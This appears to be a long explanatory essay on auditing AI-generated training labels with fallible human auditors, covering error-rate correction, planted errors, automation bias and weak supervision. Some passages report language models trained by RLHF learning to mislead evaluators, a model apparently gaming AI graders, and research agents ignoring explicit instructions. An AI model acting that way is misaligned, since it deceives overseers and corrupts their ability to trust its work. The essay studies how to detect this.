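The auditors removed 31 of the agent's 38 low-confidence labels (82%), compared with about 4% of all labels in the random sample. They were correcting the agent's work rather than labeling from scratch, so they may have let some false labels stand.

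But the agent's most common mistake was leaving labels out. In the random sample, it missed about 16% of the labels that the auditors thought should be there. A missing label has no confidence rating, so the ratings couldn't help the auditors find these omissions. If they had checked only the doubtful records, they would have concluded that the agent applied too many labels, when it actually applied too few.

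The researchers estimated the agent's accuracy from the 293 random records alone, because the full set of 318 overrepresented doubtful ones. With inverse-probability weights, they could have used all 318. Each of the 35 doubtful records would count once, because it was certain to be checked, and each of the other 283 would stand for about 4.2 records.

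## What happens when the human auditor makes mistakes?

An auditor who makes mistakes misses some false labels and wrongly marks some true ones as false. When only 1% of labels are false, the false alarms are the bigger problem, because there are 99 true labels for every false one. A more reliable second check of the labels marked false removes the false alarms with little extra work, but it cannot find the false labels the auditor missed.

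The detection rate, s, is the share of false labels that the auditor marks as false. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of true labels that the auditor marks as false. Measuring these rates requires trusted reference labels for some examples, which may not exist if the labeling model is more capable than the auditor.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured how often people disagreed with false and correct scores attributed to an AI judge of teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience saw the judge's scores for 12 videos on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The researchers had replaced some scores with false ones at least two points away on a five-point scale. The instructions warned that the AI could be wrong but did not mention planted errors. The participants disagreed with 44% of the planted scores and 10% of the correct ones. Auditors of factual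 labels might do better, since teaching quality leaves more room for disagreement than facts do, but these rates are useful for a worked example.

### Correcting the flagged share

Let p be the error rate and g the share of labels that the auditor flags as false. Some flags fall on false labels, which make up a share p of the total, and the auditor flags a fraction s of those. The rest fall on true labels, of which the auditor flags a fraction f:

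g = sp + f(1 − p)

Collecting the terms that contain p gives

g = f + (s − f)p

The flagged share is therefore f when no labels are false, and it rises in a straight line to s when all of them are. Subtracting f from both sides and dividing by s − f gives the error rate:

p = (g − f) / (s − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. With the EduPanel rates and an error rate of 1%, the auditor flags

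0.44 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.99 = 10.34%

of the labels. Anyone who took the flags at face value would overestimate the error rate tenfold. The formula recovers the true figure, since 0.0034 / 0.34 = 1%.

When false labels are common, the flagged share is too low instead. In case B, half the labels in the affected subject are false, but this auditor would flag only 27% of that subject's labels. The two kinds of mistake cancel out when about 15% of labels are false.

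The correction makes the estimate less precise because dividing by s − f multiplies the variance of g by 1/(s − f)², which is 8.7 for the EduPanel experts. The flagged share also varies more from sample to sample than the share of false labels, because false alarms are much more common than false labels. If the error rate is 1%, a perfect auditor could estimate it with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points after 10,000 checks. For the EduPanel experts, the standard error would be 0.9 points, almost as large as the error rate.

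If s and f are equal, the denominator is zero and the formula fails. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that a test equally likely to flag true and false cases gives no information about how many of each there are.

### How many more checks a fallible auditor needs

An auditor who recognises 44% of false labels has a 0.44% chance of catching one on each check when 1% of labels are false. For a 95% chance of catching at least one, the number of checks is

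ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0044) = 680

compared with 299 for a perfect auditor. But among 680 labels this auditor will flag about 70, of which about three are false. Nothing distinguishes those three from the 67 false alarms.

Without a second review, the auditor can only ask whether there are more flags than false alarms alone would produce. That means telling a flagged share of 10.34% from one of 10%. For a test that wrongly reports a problem in 5% of clean sets and detects a 1% error rate 80% of the time, the number of checks is approximately

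n = (1.645 × √(0.10 × 0.90) + 0.842 × √(0.1034 × 0.8966))² / 0.0034²

which is about 48,600. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the standard errors that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. At one minute a check, this would take one person about 20 weeks of full-time work.

Alternatively, someone with access to trusted reference labels can recheck the 70 flags. This takes about an hour and reduces the false-alarm rate to zero, so 680 checks are enough again. The error rate is then the share of confirmed false labels divided by s. Even after this recheck, if 300 checks produce no confirmed false label, the upper limit on the error rate is 2.3% instead of 1%, because the auditor would have missed more than half of any false labels in the sample.

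| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Checks for a 95% chance of catching a false label | Checks for an 80% chance of telling 1% from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 299 | 161 |
| 90% | 10% | 332 | about 8,900 |
| 44% | 10% | 680 | about 48,600 |
| 44% | 1% | 680 | about 3,800 |
| 44% | 0%, after a trusted second look | 680 | 365 |

When the goal is to tell a 1% error rate from zero, reducing false alarms helps more than catching more errors. Raising the detection rate from 44% to 90% cuts the number of checks needed (last column) from 48,600 to 8,900. Lowering the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% instead cuts it to 3,800.

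False alarms also make patterns harder to confirm. With a perfect auditor, three false labels among 20 fresh ones from a suspected subject were strong evidence of a pattern. But the EduPanel experts would flag at least three of 20 labels 34% of the time even in a subject where only 1% were false. They would need about 60 checks to confirm a pattern from flags alone. They would flag at least 11 of those 60 labels 96% of the time in the affected subject of case B, and 4% of the time in a subject where 1% were false. With a trusted second look, 20 checks would still confirm the pattern 85% of the time.

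### Measuring the auditor with planted errors

The second look also measures the false-alarm rate, because it shows how many flagged labels were true. It does not measure the detection rate, because nobody rechecks the labels the auditor passed. Finding out how many of those are false would be slow, since at an error rate of 1%, someone would have to establish reference labels for about 9,600 examples to find 96 false ones.

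It is much quicker to plant errors. The organisers take examples with trusted reference labels, reverse some of the labels, and mix them into the auditor's work. The share of planted errors that the auditor flags is an estimate of s, and the share of unaltered trusted labels that the auditor flags is an estimate of f. For a margin of 10 percentage points at 95% confidence, the number of planted errors is at most

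1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² = 96

where 0.5 is the detection rate at which the estimate varies most. EduPanel had 26 valid planted errors, which for a single auditor would give a margin of about 19 points. Twelve experts judged each of them, making 312 judgments, but judgments of the same error are not independent.

A margin of 10 points is good enough for s but hopeless for f. Suppose an auditor flags 10.34% of labels, and the true rates are those from EduPanel:

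| Detection rate used in the formula | False-alarm rate used | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | 10% | 1.0% |
| 34% | 10% | 1.4% |
| 54% | 10% | 0.8% |
| 44% | 9% | 3.8% |
| 44% | 11% | below zero |

An error of one point in f does more damage than an error of ten points in s. Choi and colleagues show that extra audit checks cannot remove the uncertainty about f and s, which depends only on the number of trusted examples used to measure the auditor. The figure of 48,600 checks applies only if f is known exactly. If the organisers instead estimated f using as many trusted labels as audit checks, they would need about 97,000 of each.

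Confidence intervals should account for uncertainty in the auditor's rates of accepting wrong labels and rejecting correct ones. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that several common intervals treat both rates as known, and that Rogan and Gladen's interval, which does not, performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation.

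Planted errors are useful only if they are about as hard to spot as the real ones. In EduPanel, the experts caught 29% of planted scores that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three, and 55% of those off by four. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) found even larger differences between types of error. In that study, 2,784 online workers checked greenhouse gas emissions figures, supposedly extracted by an AI, against tables from company reports. The workers corrected 82% of typing errors and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for what counts.

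An organiser who planted typing errors would conclude that these workers detect 82% of errors. If the real errors all came from misunderstood rules, the organiser would then estimate a true error rate of 1% as 0.38%, even if every flagged item were rechecked perfectly. Systematic errors are especially likely to be of this harder-to-detect kind, because a labeling model that misunderstands a rule will misapply it throughout.

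Dong and colleagues left out planted errors that required knowledge from outside the video to detect, so their 44% detection rate covers only errors that the experts could verify by watching. One video contained a real error of the excluded kind, which placed DNA copying in the wrong phase of cell division, and all 12 experts initially rated the explanation as essentially correct. Their detection rate for such errors could be much lower.

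The false-alarm rate can also vary between groups of labels. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, a 2026 study of human reviewers who judged vibration recordings from industrial machines, corrects for this in each group separately. It assumes a false-alarm rate of 5% to 10% for recordings with clear sounds and 15% to 30% for a group with many difficult ones. In a blind test on the hardest cases, the measured rate was 57.9%.

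Using one false-alarm rate for every group can create a pattern where none exists. Suppose an auditor has a false-alarm rate of 10% on most subjects but 20% on law, and all the law labels are correct. Applying the 10% rate to law gives an estimated error rate of 29%. Rechecking the flagged law labels would reveal the mistake.

### Rare errors and wandering attention

People tend to miss things they rarely see. Most of the evidence comes from visual search, in which participants look for a target, such as a letter T among many Ls or a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, cite experiments in which making the target rarer raised the share missed from 10% to 30% or 40%. They combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that rarity made people much less willing to report a target but did not reliably change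 their ability to tell targets from other objects. Radiologists and security staff showed no reliable advantage over novices.

The average effect may be exaggerated, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, a common sign of publication bias. Caruso and colleagues also had to leave out more than half of the eligible comparisons for lack of data. People also miss many rare targets in real workplaces. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, though these figures do not isolate the effect of rarity.

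The effect could reverse in label audits because auditors, unlike participants in the visual search experiments, usually get no feedback. In those experiments, the shift was larger when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right. When people in other experiments sorted items one at a time without feedback, making one category rarer led them to apply it more broadly. An auditor who has read hundreds of true labels might therefore start to flag borderline ones, which would raise the false-alarm rate instead of lowering the detection rate. Until someone tests this on label audits, organisers should measure both rates under realistic conditions, including a realistic share of false labels. In EduPanel, the researchers altered 34 of 120 scores, or 28%, so the experts' detection rate might be different in a set where 1% of labels are false.

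Planted errors can reduce the problem as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students search for a letter that appeared in 10% of displays. Adding 50 displays that contained the letter, with feedback after each, made the students better at finding it in the ordinary displays without increasing false alarms. Their later experiments suggest that the extra targets help by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone does not explain the benefit.

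The improvement did not carry over to other targets. In an experiment with 160 participants and two possible target letters, planting only one of them did not improve detection of the other. Similarly, auditors who often see planted arithmetic mistakes might get better at spotting those but no better at noticing that a public office has a new holder.

Airports already plant errors on a large scale, using software that projects false images of guns or explosives into X-rays of real luggage and notifies screeners as soon as they spot one. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training. A label audit could do something similar with little extra work. Adding 96 planted errors to 680 real labels would take about an hour and a half of extra checking and raise the proportion of false labels among those the auditor sees from 1% to about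 13%.

Mind wandering may account for many of the misses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 60 people who each completed 1,420 searches. The target appeared in 10% of the displays for some participants and 50% for others. After one in four searches, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the task or about something else. Participants missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in most analyses this explained much of why rare targets were missed more often. However, the researchers could not assign people to mind-wander, and their analyses gave different estimates of how much rarity directly affected misses. They conclude that mind wandering and rarity itself probably both matter.

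Hurrying has a similar effect. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites a study of patent examiners whose promotions left them with fewer hours for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

*Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) warns that the quality of labeling declines over a session, and recommends giving each person the items in a different random order. In an audit, this spreads the errors caused by tiredness across subjects. If every auditor checked the subjects alphabetically, they would be least alert for the last ones, and more likely to miss false labels about zoology than about astronomy. The paper also recommends that labelers pass a test on examples with known answers before they start. Such a test can screen out people who do not understand the task,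 but it cannot show how alert the rest will be after three hours.

### Whether the auditor should see the AI's label

In a blind check, the auditor judges the example without seeing the AI's label, and a program then compares the auditor's verdict with that label. In a non-blind check, the auditor sees the AI's label and decides whether to accept it. Non-blind checking is usually faster, but it exposes the auditor to automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting evidence against them.

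Beck and colleagues' experiment shows how the design of a non-blind check can affect the result. Workers saw figures "according to the AI" and had to say whether each was correct. Half of them also had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one. That group rejected fewer figures overall, so they wrongly rejected fewer correct figures but missed more false ones. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference. Among workers who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, those with more favourable views of it missed more of the false figures.

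Every worker in that experiment saw an AI figure, so it doesn't show how many errors they would have caught without one. Other research is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The four that found none had experts do tasks that resembled their real work, while many of the nine used paid online participants with little reason to care about the outcome. Professional auditors who are accountable for their verdicts may therefore be less prone to this bias.

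Seeing an AI's verdict can even improve human scoring. The EduPanel experts first scored the videos blind. After they saw the AI's genuine scores, their average distance from the reference score fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points, and they agreed with one another more. No group scored the videos twice without seeing the AI's scores, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The reference scores also came from a researcher who had read the AI's comments, and the improvement was smaller when Dong and colleagues used references based only on the blind human scores.

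An audit is meant to catch the AI's errors, and greater agreement among auditors is not reassuring if they have all seen the same AI label. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work in which annotators' errors were more systematic when they started from automatic labels than when they worked from scratch. If auditors tend to accept the same false labels, adding more auditors will not help much.

The experts in EduPanel also tended to notice errors without acting on them. They changed their own scores in 21% of cases where the AI's score was a planted error, hardly more than the 17% where the AI's score was correct. An audit that counted only corrections would have missed many of the errors they noticed. It is better to let auditors record disagreement with a single click and leave the correction for later.

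A non-blind check is hard to interpret, as an audit by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* illustrates. They used a language model to classify what had gone wrong in 60 AI-written disaster response plans. Three human reviewers then examined all 60 with the model's labels in view, and none of them changed a label. Chen and colleagues state that this was AI-assisted review, not independent blind annotation.

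The reviewers accepted all 60 labels, which may well have been right. An automatic check agreed with the model about which three of the 60 plans were really equivalent to the correct one. But reviewers who accept everything would produce the same result as reviewers who check carefully and find nothing wrong. The result does suggest that these reviewers were unusually reluctant to object or that the cases were unusually clear, because someone who wrongly rejects 10% of correct labels would have only a 0.2% chance of accepting 60 correct labels in a row. Including a few deliberately wrong labels would have shown whether the reviewers were able and willing to disagree.

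In the CyberGym audit, people judged 90 cases without seeing the model's labels and found that two of the labels were false. The two audits covered different tasks, so comparing them does not show that blind checking caused the difference. Agreement in a blind check is stronger evidence that a label is correct, because the auditor reached the same verdict without knowing the model's.

Blind checking has its own drawback, since every mistake the auditor makes on a label the AI got right becomes a false alarm. Suppose the labels are either "correct" or "incorrect", and a blind auditor gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time regardless of the AI's label. The auditor then catches 90% of the AI's errors and raises a false alarm on 10% of the labels the AI got right. If 1% of the AI's labels are wrong, most disagreements will still be the auditor's fault, so someone needs to resolve them using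 trusted references. The AI's label can be useful at that stage, once the auditor has committed to a verdict.

### Human checks that people hand to AI

A blind check is no longer blind if the auditor asks an AI model for the answer. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, a September article for the news site 404 Media, that companies had dismissed contractors for using AI when they were supposed to supply human judgments for improving OpenAI's models. One contractor said that people used AI "all the time" and that "tons" had been caught, and another admitted having done it. Mercor, which had hired two of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

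The evidence comes from a few anonymous contractors and some internal documents. It shows that managers find contractors' use of AI hard to detect, but not how common it is. In one document, reviewers were told not to use AI detection software, because it is unreliable, and to judge the overall pattern of a contractor's work instead. Signs of AI use included repetitive wording and suspiciously fast completion.

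Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Even a few such people can badly distort an audit. Suppose one auditor in ten flags a random half of the labels, while the others perform like the EduPanel experts. If the true error rate is 1%, the team would flag 14.3% of labels, and correcting for the honest auditors' error rates would give an estimated error rate of 13%.

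Planted errors would soon expose the random auditor, who would flag about half of them and about half of the true labels. They might not expose an auditor who pastes each question into a chatbot, because the chatbot could recognise most planted errors. But the chatbot would miss errors that it shares with the labeling model. In case B, an auditor who consulted the labeling model would approve every false label about public offices. Planted errors would detect this only if they included false labels that the labeling model had produced and people had caught in earlier audits.

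## Do audits still work when the labeling model knows more than the auditor?

An auditor can still find false labels when the labeling model knows more, as long as the two make different mistakes and someone can settle their disagreements with evidence. Checking more labels will not reveal mistakes that they both make.

Suppose a labeling model judges 99% of answers correctly and an auditor, working blind, judges 90% correctly. Each verdict is either "correct" or "incorrect", and the two make their errors independently. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

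0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.10 = 0.108

If a model mislabels 1% of items in a two-class task and an auditor independently mislabels 10%, they disagree on 10.8% of labels. The auditor is right and the model wrong on only 0.9% of labels, or about 8% of the disagreements. An auditor who overwrote every disputed label would fix 9 wrong labels in every 1,000 and make 99 correct ones wrong, raising the error rate from 1% to 10%.

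If the auditor is 99% accurate and the model 90%, the disagreement rate stays the same:

| Per 1,000 labels | Model 99% accurate, auditor 90% | Model 90% accurate, auditor 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 108 | 108 |
| Disagreements in which the auditor is right | 9 | 99 |
| False labels that the auditor approves | 1 | 1 |

If the labeling model and the auditor have error rates a and b, they disagree at a rate of a + b − 2ab. Swapping a and b leaves this rate unchanged, so the rate alone cannot show which one is wrong more often. The correction formula for a fallible auditor would resolve this, but only if there are trusted reference labels for measuring the auditor's errors.

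The auditor's overall accuracy is a poor substitute for those measurements. Choi and colleagues point out that a judge who accepts nearly everything will look accurate when most answers are correct. If 1% of labels were wrong, an auditor who approved every label would be 99% accurate and would catch none of the errors.

When an AI and a human labeler disagree, either can be right. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) ran an AI fact-checker on claims that people had already labeled, then had experts judge some of the disputed claims blind. On the ExpertQA dataset, the fact-checker disagreed with 90 of 200 human labels. The researchers set aside 14 sentences that made no checkable claim and drew 30 of the other 76 at random. The experts sided with the AI on 28 of those 30, but they could use AI tools themselves, which may have biased the result.

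On SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, the fact-checker disagreed with 29 of 188 labels. In 12 of these cases, the dataset's own evidence did not support its label. For example, the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer was labeled as supported because a study had found no convincing link for the gene's common variants, but a rare variant does raise the risk. Of the other 17 disputes, the experts felt able to decide ten, and they agreed with the original label in six.

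A third judge can break the tie, at least on paper. When two judges with error rates a and b make independent errors, their disagreement rate d satisfies

1 − 2d = (1 − 2a)(1 − 2b)

Three judges give three equations of this kind with three unknown error rates. The disagreement rates are enough to solve them if each judge is right more than half the time. For example, if the third judge is wrong on 5% of labels, it will disagree with the model on 5.9% and with the auditor on 14%, and solving the equations gives the correct error rates of 1% for the model, 10% for the auditor and 5% for the third judge.

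The method gives wrong estimates if two of the judges share errors. Suppose the third judge is another AI model, and it shares a misconception with the labeling model that makes both of them wrong on an additional 5% of labels. The equations now give the labeling model an error rate of 0.7%, when its true rate is about 6%. They give the auditor, who doesn't have the misconception, an error rate of 14%, when the true rate is still 10%.

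### Errors that the model and the auditor share

Suppose the auditor in case B learned who holds each public office from sources as old as the labeling model's training text, and never looks anyone up. This auditor will approve all 10,000 false labels. The rule of three's upper limit on the error rate will fall with every clean check, and once the auditor has checked all million labels, the estimate will be zero with no sampling uncertainty. The true rate is still 1%, so extra checks only make the auditor more confident in a wrong estimate.

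A shared error survives even in labels that the auditor checked, whereas sampling error comes from the unchecked ones. Choi and colleagues make a related distinction by asking what the checked labels establish on their own. If an auditor has checked 30% of the labels and found them all true, the accuracy of the whole set could be anything from 30% to 100%. Random selection justifies a much narrower range, because the unchecked labels probably resemble the checked ones. But it doesn't help with labels the auditor cannot judge, because drawing one doesn't reveal whether it is true.

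An auditor who recognises this can report a second range. Let u be the share of labels that the auditor cannot judge, and p the error rate among the rest. The overall error rate then lies between

(1 − u)p and (1 − u)p + u

Suppose the auditor admits to being out of date on public offices, which make up 2% of the data, and finds no errors in a complete check of everything else. The overall error rate is between 0% and 2%, and the auditor needs a newer source to narrow it further. But people with a misconception usually don't know they have it, so they will not report the affected labels as ones they cannot judge.

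Misconceptions are seldom universal, and a team of auditors may include someone who knows better. Suppose one auditor in ten knows who holds the offices now. If each label goes to one auditor at random, the team detects 10% of the false labels, and 2,995 checks give a 95% chance that somebody flags one. Now suppose that three auditors vote on each label. A false label is caught only if at least two of the three know better, and the chance of that is

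3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

The team would have to check about 10,700 labels, with three verdicts on each, to have the same chance of catching an error. Voting removes scattered mistakes, but it also overrules an auditor who is the only one to get a label right. Reviewing the evidence behind a lone objection is better.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

One reason to expect human checking to fail is that the mistakes better models still make are the ones people are worst at finding. Suppose 90% of examples are easy and 10% are hard, and an auditor catches 90% of the false labels on easy examples and 10% of those on hard ones. An older labeling model is wrong on 10% of each kind, so the auditor catches 82% of its false labels. A newer model is wrong on 0.1% of the easy examples and 9% of the hard ones. Its overall error rate is about 1%, but the auditor catches only 17% of its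 false labels.

The auditor's skill hasn't changed, but a detection rate measured on the older model's errors now greatly overstates the share of the newer model's errors that the auditor catches. If the auditor doesn't know enough to recognize any of the new errors, the detection rate is zero and the audit can't measure how common they are.

Checking an answer often takes less skill than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 may take dozens of tries, but checking that 83 and 97 work takes one multiplication. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by researchers at Princeton, describes an experiment in which this gap appeared within a single AI system. The researchers gave AI agents the main questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents reviewed their own drafts with AI tools, and these reviews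 raised many of the problems that human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings.

The advantage of checking work over doing it is smaller for training labels than for most kinds of work, because a label usually gives a verdict without the reasoning behind it. An auditor who sees only the word "correct" beside an answer has to judge the answer from scratch, as the labeling model did. The model's work helps the auditor only if it includes something to inspect, such as a source, a calculation or a chain of reasoning. Even then, it is easier to show that an argument contains an error than that it contains none.

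A weaker auditor can also look for faults that can be detected without knowing the right answer, such as contradictory labels. If a labeling model judges every answer twice and reverses its verdict on 2% of them, at least 1% of its verdicts are false, because two contradictory labels cannot both be true. In the CyberGym audit, the two rounds of labels differed on 107 of 1,507 tasks, so an auditor who knew nothing about computer security could have worked out that at least 107 of the 3,014 labels, or 3.6%, were wrong.

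An auditor who knows less than the labeling model can also check its citations and whether it followed rules. The auditor can look up a cited paper to see whether it exists, and can usually tell whether it concerns the right subject. The Princeton researchers found that their agents ignored explicit instructions about how long to spend exploring, how often to request reviews, and how long the paper could be. Detecting those failures takes only a clock and a page count, not expertise in the subject.

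Checks of this kind give a minimum for the error rate but no maximum, because a model that is consistently wrong does not contradict itself. In case B, it could even cite a real newspaper article that was accurate when published. To notice the problem, an auditor would have to think to check the article's date, which is easy to do.

### Early experiments with weak supervisors

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI used a small AI model as a stand-in for human supervisors. They had a model at about the level of GPT-2 label a dataset, then fine-tuned the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels. GPT-4 became more accurate than the labels. When they added a training term that encouraged GPT-4 to trust its own confident answers, it performed about as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks.

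The method worked much less well on preference labels, the kind used to train chatbots. The researchers also warned that human errors might be easier for a strong model to imitate than a small model's errors. Their experiment tested what a successor model learns from bad labels, but not whether people could find those labels. If the successor avoids learning some of the errors in its labels, an audit of those labels will overstate the harm. But a successor that learns to predict its supervisors' misconceptions will reproduce them.

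In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models to win evaluators' approval on questions about long passages and on programming problems. People then had a few minutes to judge each answer. Training made the answers more convincing without making them more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose by 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs. Nobody had instructed the models to deceive, but training rewarded answers that won approval, including wrong ones whose arguments hid the mistake.

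The same concern applies to automatic graders. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, judges that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not match what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression rather than a measurement. When labels come with reasons, the reasons make checking easier, but they can also persuade the auditor to accept a false label, especially if training rewarded the labeling model for being persuasive.

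### DeepFact and the difference between auditing and deferring

*DeepFact* (March 2026) tested whether an AI's reasons help or mislead experts who are checking claims from deep research reports. These reports are long reviews of the scientific literature that AI systems write after searching the web. Checking a single claim can take hours because the evidence may be spread over several papers.

Huang and colleagues recruited PhD students who had published in fields such as control theory, public health and environmental engineering. Each student wrote six research questions in their specialty, received an AI report on each, and chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. The test set has 15 reports, which implies five experts. The sampling favoured claims that mattered most to each report and claims that an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful.

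Among the 621 test claims, the researchers hid 143 whose answers they knew. They made 120 of these by inserting an error into a real sentence, such as a misattributed citation, a reversed cause and effect, or a missing qualification. The other 23 were narrow claims that a cited source supported. The experts knew about the hidden tests and knew that their full pay depended on passing them. Without an AI's verdicts, they judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly.

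In three further rounds, the experts reviewed an AI agent's verdict and reasons wherever it disagreed with the current label. The researchers told them that both the agents' verdicts and the human labels contained mistakes, but not how good each agent was. The agents became stronger each round, and the experts' accuracy rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%.

The experts may have scored better because they weighed the evidence, or only because they copied a more accurate AI. A breakdown by Huang and colleagues helps distinguish these explanations. Its totals match those of the first round, in which the agent ran on GPT-4.1.

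| Expert alone | AI agent | Expert after seeing the agent's reasons | Share of hidden claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% |

The agent was right on about 73% of the claims, so experts who always deferred to it would have scored about 73%. The experts actually scored 80%. They switched 80% of the time when they had been wrong and the agent was right, but only 17% of the time when they had been right and the agent was wrong. Blind deference would have made those two rates equal. So the experts in this round were auditing the agent, even though it was more accurate than they were on their own.

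The later rounds are harder to interpret. An expert who copied an AI that was right 91% of the time would also score 91%, so a rising score does not by itself show that the experts kept using their own judgment. The same experts also rechecked the same claims each round, and no comparison group rechecked them without an AI's help. Some of the improvement may have come from a second look and growing familiarity with the papers.

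The expert and the agent were both wrong on 11.2% of the hidden claims, and the experts corrected none of these errors (last row of the table). Reviews happened when the two disagreed, so nothing drew attention to these claims. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 10.7%. The overlap therefore looks mostly like coincidence, since each made many mistakes, and a better agent could expose such errors later by disagreeing with the expert. But a misconception shared by the experts and all the agents would have gone uncorrected in every round.

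The hidden claims also limit how far the scores apply elsewhere. About 84% were false, so an expert who rejected them all would have scored 84%, well above the experts' unaided result. Only 27% of the test claims that the researchers had not altered lacked support. Accuracy on such a mixture is a poor guide to how an auditor would do where 1% of labels are false, because it does not separate the detection rate from the false-alarm rate. The researchers also had to verify each planted error themselves, so the test could include only errors that people can recognise, and it cannot show how experts would do with mistakes beyond human knowledge.

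Reviewing disagreements took less time than labeling from scratch. The unaided round took 65.5% of the experts' time, and the three audit rounds together took the rest. The researchers also simulated reviewing only a random share of the disagreements. Reviewing three quarters of them gave a final accuracy of 89.5%, close to the 90.9% from reviewing them all, but reviewing one quarter gave 76.2%.

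A second expert may not help much, because expertise is so narrow. In a pilot study, a specialist in reinforcement learning for language models was slower and less accurate on a report about document retrieval systems, and vice versa. Second annotators from a neighbouring specialty often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate. Huang and colleagues describe these effects but give no figures.

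### Proofs, code, forecasts and value judgments

A factual label is easiest to audit when a source can confirm or refute it. A proof needs no outside source, since everything that matters should be on the page, but it can be too long for an auditor to check. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports on an AI-made proof about Yang-Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, whose written version runs to 1,147 pages. Sampling is a poor way to check such a proof, because one bad step can invalidate all of it. If the only fatal gap were on one page, an auditor who read 300 pages at random would have a 26% chance of reading that page.

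The physicists OpenAI appointed affirmed a different version of the proof, written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The ordinary written version remained unreleased. With a Lean proof, people mainly have to check that the formal statement and definitions match the problem, which is a much smaller task than following the argument. To audit an ordinary written proof, a person still needs to know enough mathematics to recognise a gap. The people in the ProofVerifier audit knew enough to overturn many unanimous AI verdicts on competition problems, but that does not show they could do the same at the frontier of research.

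Auditors can run code as well as read it, so an auditor who could not have written a program can still notice when it crashes or gives the wrong total. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* describes a 12-week study in which 936 AI agents carried out research and reviewed one another's papers. When the agents judged only the text of a paper, they often overlooked errors in its experimental code. Running the code and data exposed flaws that these reviews had missed.

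A program that passes its tests may still be wrong, because the tests cover only the cases that someone thought of. In the 2024 experiment on misleading evaluators, some of the trained models' programs were wrong but passed all the tests that the human evaluators had written. An auditor can therefore often confirm that a program is broken by running it, but confirming that it is correct may take as much insight as writing it.

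A forecast can be harder to check than to produce, because nobody has a reference label until the outcome is known. In early 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to automate his own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that AI failed all the tasks he set, and that he forecast this would change by the end of the decade. No auditor can yet mark that forecast as true or false, however much they know.

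An auditor can spot contradictions before the outcomes are known. If a model gives a 30% chance of a recession next year and a 40% chance of both a recession and a change of government that year, the auditor can see the mistake without knowing any economics. Accuracy takes longer to establish. An auditor needs about 70 resolved forecasts to tell a forecaster whose "90%" events happen 90% of the time from one whose "90%" events happen 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of wrongly faulting the good forecaster and a 20% risk of missing the bad one. The auditor would need more if the events depended on one another, as economic events often do.

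When labels are value judgments, it is unclear what it would mean for the labeling model to know more than the auditor. One claim in the datasets that Huang and colleagues re-examined was that China's Olympic success had been remarkable since the 1980s. The human label was "false" and the AI fact-checker's was "true", but Huang and colleagues concluded that nobody could verify the claim because "remarkable" is subjective. An audit of such labels can measure only how well they match the views of particular people. If the purpose is to predict which of two essays a group of readers will prefer, those readers' choices are the reference labels, and the model cannot be right if all the readers disagree with it.

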